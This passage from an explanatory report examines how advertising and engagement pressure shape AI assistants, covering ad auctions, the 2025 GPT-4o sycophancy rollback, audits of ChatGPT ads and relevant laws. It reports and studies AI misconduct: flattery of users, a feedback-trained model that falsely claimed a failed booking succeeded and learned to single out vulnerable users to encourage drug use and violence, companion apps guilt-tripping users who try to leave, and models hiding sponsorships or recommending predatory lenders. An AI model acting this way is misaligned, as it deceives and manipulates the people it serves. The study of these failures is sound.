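If shaping the segment is worth 5 cents to the shop and it bids 5 cents, it gains 0.45 × 5 − 1.0 = 1.25 cents on average. If it bid only 3 cents, it would have a 30% chance of shaping the segment, and would pay 0.4 cents and gain 1.1 cents on average. So the shop does best by bidding what the ad is worth to it.

This solves the advertisers' problem but creates one for readers. The winning ad influences how the model writes a whole segment, perhaps including what it leaves out, so it is unclear which words a label should cover. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) goes further and proposes auctioning influence over the model's internal representation of a brand. A higher payment makes the brand more prominent in the answer, which need not contain any separate ad text to label.

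### How many users could a company afford to lose?

I have found no published estimate that sets the revenue from steering against the value of the users it would drive away. 

The break-even point is easy to calculate, though. If a company earns *A* from ads and *S* from everything else, and steering raises ad revenue by a share *g*, the gain disappears once the company loses this share of its users:

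ℓ = gA / (A(1 + g) + S)

The formula assumes that the people who leave are worth as much as those who stay. The table uses three possible gains, the smallest of which is the increase in clicks at Meta. The other two come from the book experiment, where covert persuasion produced 52% more sponsored choices than neutral placement in the same chat, and open persuasion produced 128% more.

| Gain in ad revenue | OpenAI now ($2 billion from ads, $48 billion from the rest) | OpenAI's 2030 target ($100 billion and $184 billion) | Company with ads only |
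|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 6% |
| 52% | 2.0% | 15% | 34% |
| 128% | 4.9% | 31% | 56% |

At present, OpenAI would lose money on even the strongest steering if one in 20 of each kind of customer left. If it met its 2030 target, it could lose almost a third of them and still break even. The last column also applies to a company whose paying customers don't care how it treats free users. In that case only people who see ads would leave, and many of them could leave before the company lost money on steering.

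The gains of 52% and 128% would be worth about $1.0 billion and $2.6 billion a year on ChatGPT's current ads, compared with $80 million to $1.1 billion for personal data. These estimates are probably much too high for a real market. They come from a single session in which everyone had to pick a book and nobody paid for it. They also depend on advertisers paying the same for every sale, even though some sales would only have moved from one advertiser to another. However, the sponsored books were random, and a real company would promote products that suited the user, which should make persuasion easier.

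The number of users who would leave is harder to guess. In the book experiment, 22% of people who used the persuasive chatbot reported bias, as did 15% of those who used the covert one. The detection figures imply that about 10% reported bias even when the chatbot only placed sponsored books first, so covert steering made few additional people suspicious. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share of people in the persuasion groups who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or about a seventh of those who had kept it. People who regret choosing a book wouldn't necessarily stop using the assistant.

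A company also can't rely on users not noticing, because outsiders can ask an assistant the same question thousands of times, as Wu and colleagues did, and publish the results. One such report could reach every user at once, including businesses that never see an ad.

Companies can measure part of the trade-off with experiments. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes an online retailer's randomized test of a pre-sale chatbot on 44,000 shoppers whose purchases it could see. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) uses an experiment in which an app platform varied the number of ads in search results for about 5 million users over 66 days. A company that runs an AI assistant could similarly vary how much the assistant steers users, then measure both ad revenue and how many users stay. But such a test would miss the damage from a public scandal, because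 the news would also drive away users the company had never steered.

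## What commercial pressure has done to assistants in use

In April 2025, OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model, on a small number of users. They liked it, so the company released it to everyone. Three days later it began withdrawing the update, because ChatGPT had become so flattering that users were complaining and mocking it. ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, so a company's pursuit of users' approval can lead to flattery even without advertisers.

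### What went wrong with GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains these updates by scoring the model's answers on a mix of signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

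An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 7.5, while users' ratings give them 6 and 8. If users' ratings make up a share *w* of the total score, the flattering answer wins when

7.5(1 − w) + 8w > 8(1 − w) + 6w

That is true whenever *w* is above 0.2. Giving users' ratings a little too much weight is enough to make the assistant flatter people, even if nobody intends it to.

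OpenAI could still have caught the problem before release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that test users preferred the new version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and that the company released the update anyway because users had responded well. Its published rules for model behavior, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no specific test for it before release.

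| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late March 2025 | Released an earlier update, GG |
| April 24–25 | Released HH |
| April 27 | Changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm |
| April 28 | Began replacing HH with GG |
| August | Made GPT-5, which was less validating, the default |
| October | Set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year |
| February 13, 2026 | Retired GPT-4o |

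The rollback didn't end the sycophancy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and those included GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG to preserve its improvements in math, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Some of these people might have had a crisis anyway, and the cases don't show how common the problem was.

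### How much of this was about money?

The evidence for the link to users' approval is strong, because OpenAI describes the new signal and the role of the user tests. The evidence for the link to return visits is a little weaker because it comes mainly from unnamed employees, although OpenAI says its tests look at "usage patterns". Neither OpenAI's account nor the employees' shows that anyone chose HH to raise revenue. But people who use ChatGPT every day are probably more likely to pay for it, so a company that wants subscribers has reason to watch the same numbers.

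OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is partly right, but people return to an assistant that tells them they are brilliant as well as to one that is useful, so a high return rate could reflect either flattery or usefulness.

The clearest evidence of a usage target comes from October 2025, when Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's internal messages. A memo linked to the announcement included the goal of 5% more users. At the November 2026 ad revenue run rate of $2 billion, that increase would be worth about $100 million a year in ads, plus any subscription revenue from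 the new users.

That same month, Altman said OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users can now choose among several personalities. This is the best-documented case of competition pushing OpenAI back toward a warmer assistant, though a warmer tone isn't necessarily sycophantic.

### Why approval rewards flattery

Several experiments have found that people prefer sycophantic assistants. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the model more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective assistant 3.66 for respect on average and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47.

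*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to a market test. Five hundred people chatted briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Still, 45% chose one of the other two, so a company could also attract many people with an assistant that doesn't flatter them.

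A company can end up with a flattering assistant without training on any of these preferences. It can produce several versions for other reasons and keep the one users like best, as OpenAI did with HH. Averages also hide harm to small groups. Suppose an update makes 2% of users return twice as often because it endorses their delusions, and changes nothing for everyone else. Average visits rise by 2%, so the update passes the company's test.

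Data about users may make this worse. An assistant that remembers a user's theory about the universe, for example, can keep praising it for months. OpenAI saw some cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user added to the effects of sycophancy, but it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy.

### Models trained on simulated users

Five months before HH, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how far training on approval can go. They worked as follows:

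1. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose developer had trained it to behave safely.
2. Other language models played users and gave its conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. They trained the model to produce more of what got a thumbs-up and less of what got a thumbs-down.
4. They repeated this with new conversations until the ratings stopped improving.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when the user wanted encouragement.

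In the most worrying result, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, and the assistant learned to recognize and encourage them while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. Mixing safety examples into the training improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but the assistant sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

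The experiment made targeting easier than it would be in practice. Williams and colleagues included hints in each vulnerable user's background that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which gave the model a clear cue. They also trained the model on users' ratings alone, whereas OpenAI combines ratings with many other signals. The experiment is good evidence that training on users' approval can lead a model to manipulate people, but not of how often this happens in products.

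Users' ratings probably did make HH, a version of GPT-4o, more sycophantic, which supports part of the result in a real product. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reports that HH had learned to single out vulnerable people. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block sycophantic models even when user tests look good. A comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

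### Companion apps

Companion apps sell conversation with an artificial friend or partner, so the time people spend on them is closer to being the product than it is with ChatGPT. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines how these apps respond when users try to leave. The researchers had a GPT model play the user on six apps, including Character.ai, PolyBuzz and Talkie. After four replies from the companion, it sent a message like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers recorded 200 responses to these goodbyes from each app.

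The manipulative responses fell into six types of tactic. Some companions implied that they would be hurt if the user left. Others pressed the user with questions, ignored the goodbye, or played on the user's fear of missing out.

These responses would suit a company that earns more when people stay, but they aren't evidence that any company aimed for them. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might write clingy goodbyes even if no one trained it to increase engagement. To learn whether a company intended these responses, investigators would need to see how it trained its companions and whether it kept particular versions because people stayed longer. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.ai, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm.

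Replika has a firmer link to revenue because it charged for intimacy directly. Many users fell in love with their companions, and when the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Replika was using OpenAI's technology by 2020. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's staff argued over whether to allow this, and the two companies eventually parted ways. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, said the harm to some users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

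Longer use can go together with harm, though it isn't always a sign of it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may chat more, so this doesn't show that chatting caused their problems.

### Have ads changed ChatGPT's answers?

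OpenAI employees discussed giving sponsored information "preferential treatment" in ChatGPT's answers, according to a report by The Information quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads May Prioritize Sponsored Content In AI Responses* (2025). For example, someone who asked about mascara might see an ad for the cosmetics chain Sephora, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI may embed sponsored content directly into ChatGPT responses*. Other designs put ads in a sidebar. The version OpenAI launched in February 2026 shows ads below the answer.

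OpenAI says these ads don't influence answers. In March, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users rarely dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures. Fewer than a fifth of users saw an ad on a given day that month, so an average across all users could have hidden a loss of trust among those who did. Trust is also a poor measure of whether answers are biased, because users who don't notice steering have no reason to trust the assistant less. In the book experiment, most people didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them.

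The largest outside study of both ads and answers comes from SE Ranking, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports that the company entered 50,006 commercial prompts in July and got 12,974 ads, all below the answer. ChatGPT cited the advertiser's site in only 3.63% of the answers above those ads and mentioned the brand in 4.44%. Google's AI Mode cited advertisers more often, in 11.53% of cases.

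These results rule out a scheme in which every advertiser gets a mention, but not a smaller effect, because SE Ranking didn't check how often ChatGPT would have mentioned the same brands without ads. If that rate is 3%, paying for ads raised mentions by almost half, but if it is 5%, paying for ads slightly reduced them.

Academic researchers have also audited ChatGPT's ads with 91 simulated accounts. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they collected 3,602 ads and found them clearly separated from the answers. The odds of seeing an ad fell by 2% for each additional $1,000 in the median household income associated with an account, so a difference of $20,000 would lower them by about a third. The audit didn't test whether ads change answers, and three of the researchers, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), describe it in *Understanding the beginning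 of advertising on ChatGPT* as a study of who sees ads.

Users' complaints are weaker evidence. In December 2025, before ChatGPT had ads, a paying subscriber asked about Windows encryption and got a link to shop at Target. Gizmodo explained that the link wasn't an ad, though Target had recently announced a feature connecting ChatGPT to its store. OpenAI's promise about ads doesn't obviously cover links to commercial partners. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* claims that brands' visibility in answers began to shift on December 1. But OpenAI changes its models often, so the timing could easily be a coincidence.

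### What happens when models see ads

An ad could influence an answer without anyone intending it to. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by doctors. A clearly labeled drug ad raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. OpenAI separates its ad system from the model that writes ChatGPT's answers, so this could affect ChatGPT only if ad text still reached that model, for example when a user continues a conversation after an ad has appeared.

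Wu and colleagues tested what models do when a company asks them to favor sponsors. When a user asked to book a particular flight, every model sometimes suggested a sponsored alternative. On average, the models failed to mention the sponsorship in 65% of those cases, though they didn't lie about prices or flight times. Some also recommended a sponsor likely to harm the user, and GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory lender 71% of the time.

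These results show that a company could introduce steering with a few lines of instructions, without retraining the model, and that users might not be told. They aren't evidence about ChatGPT's ads, since nothing shows that OpenAI gives ChatGPT such instructions.

### The missing test

No outside study published by early December 2026 appears to have properly tested whether ads change ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't check this themselves because they can't see how OpenAI trains its models. But outsiders could learn a lot by comparing answers.

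Free users can turn ads off, so researchers could send the same prompts from free accounts with ads on and ads off, then count how often the answers mention the advertisers. Starting from a rate of 4.4%, the number of answers needed in each group to have a good chance of detecting a one-point increase is about

16 × 0.044 × 0.956 / 0.01² ≈ 6,700

SE Ranking collected almost twice that many answers with ads, so a sample of that size is feasible. Researchers would also need to check for subtler changes, such as more caveats about an advertiser's rivals.

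This comparison would miss a model that OpenAI had trained to favor advertisers in everyone's answers. To detect that bias, researchers could record how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after the brand starts advertising, and compare the change with that of similar brands that never advertise. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) takes a related approach, comparing how favorably different companies' models treat news stories about each company. It finds that some systems play down their own makers' controversies. With suitable comparisons, outsiders can detect commercial bias without knowing how a model was trained.

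### Competition and reputation

Users who dislike ads can switch to a rival. Anthropic advertises its refusal to run ads, and in early 2026 Google was holding off on ads in its Gemini app, according to Search Engine Journal. The risk of losing users restrains OpenAI only while good ad-free alternatives exist. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that Anthropic will eventually need ads too. That seems unlikely to happen soon, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, but OpenAI would face less restraint if its rivals ran short of money at the same time.

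*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) adds that better models sharpen this conflict. A more capable assistant understands what users want, which makes its ads more valuable, but users also lose more when ads interfere with its help.

Competition does nothing to discourage flattery if people like it. The Code Orange suggests that competition can even encourage it, since OpenAI was worried about losing users to rivals with more appealing assistants. Competition should therefore restrain intrusive ads better than it restrains sycophancy or hidden steering.

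Reputational pressure works quickly when bad behavior is obvious. The outcry over HH forced OpenAI to act within days, but the less blatant GG stayed in use for months. OpenAI will also sometimes disappoint attached users. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite their protests, though Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it daily, so OpenAI probably lost little. Reputational pressure didn't keep ads out of ChatGPT. Altman called them a "last resort" in May 2024, and OpenAI announced them 20 months later.

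### Published rules

OpenAI's rules failed to stop HH, and its rules for ads have changed quickly. At launch, OpenAI said that ads couldn't appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics. By August it allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its ad rules four times since March (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). In SE Ranking's July data, ads already appeared on 28.69% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its rules, because a search for a health product may not count as a sensitive conversation, but it suggests that the rules protected less than a reader of the February announcement would expect.

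These reports don't show that OpenAI loosened the rules because revenue fell short. But a company can rewrite its own rules when they become expensive, as University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) warned before the first ad appeared. Some promises also leave room for the behavior they seem to forbid. OpenAI says it doesn't optimize for time spent, but a goal of 5% more daily users is compatible with that promise because it measures how many people return.

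A company's models may break its rules even when the company means to follow them. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to act only in the customer's interest, it still often recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. The same kind of instruction worked on many other models. Companies therefore have to test whether a model obeys a rule, as OpenAI learned from HH.

### Laws

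Laws should constrain companies better than promises do, because a company can't waive a law when it needs money. In the United States, the FTC Act bans deceptive advertising. As Wu and colleagues explain, the FTC treats a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but secretly depends on payment. A company whose assistant recommended sponsors without saying so could therefore break the law. The FTC has also condemned repeated prompts that wear people down until they agree.

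But a regulator first has to detect the steering, which is hard without the kind of test described above. A company can also satisfy a disclosure rule with a label, and labels did little to protect people in the book experiment. *Just Ask for a Table* identifies harmful sponsored products as the case where users' own precautions aren't enough, so banning recommendations of such products would probably help more than labels.

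The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause significant harm. The ban probably wouldn't cover an assistant that persuades someone to buy slightly worse shoes, although a company could earn a lot from doing this millions of times. In the US, Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about ads and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot ads aimed at minors, according to *Monetizing Intelligence*. OpenAI already says it doesn't show ads to minors, so the bill would mainly stop the company from reversing that policy. A ban on ads wouldn't stop a company from making its assistant flatter teenagers so that they keep coming back.
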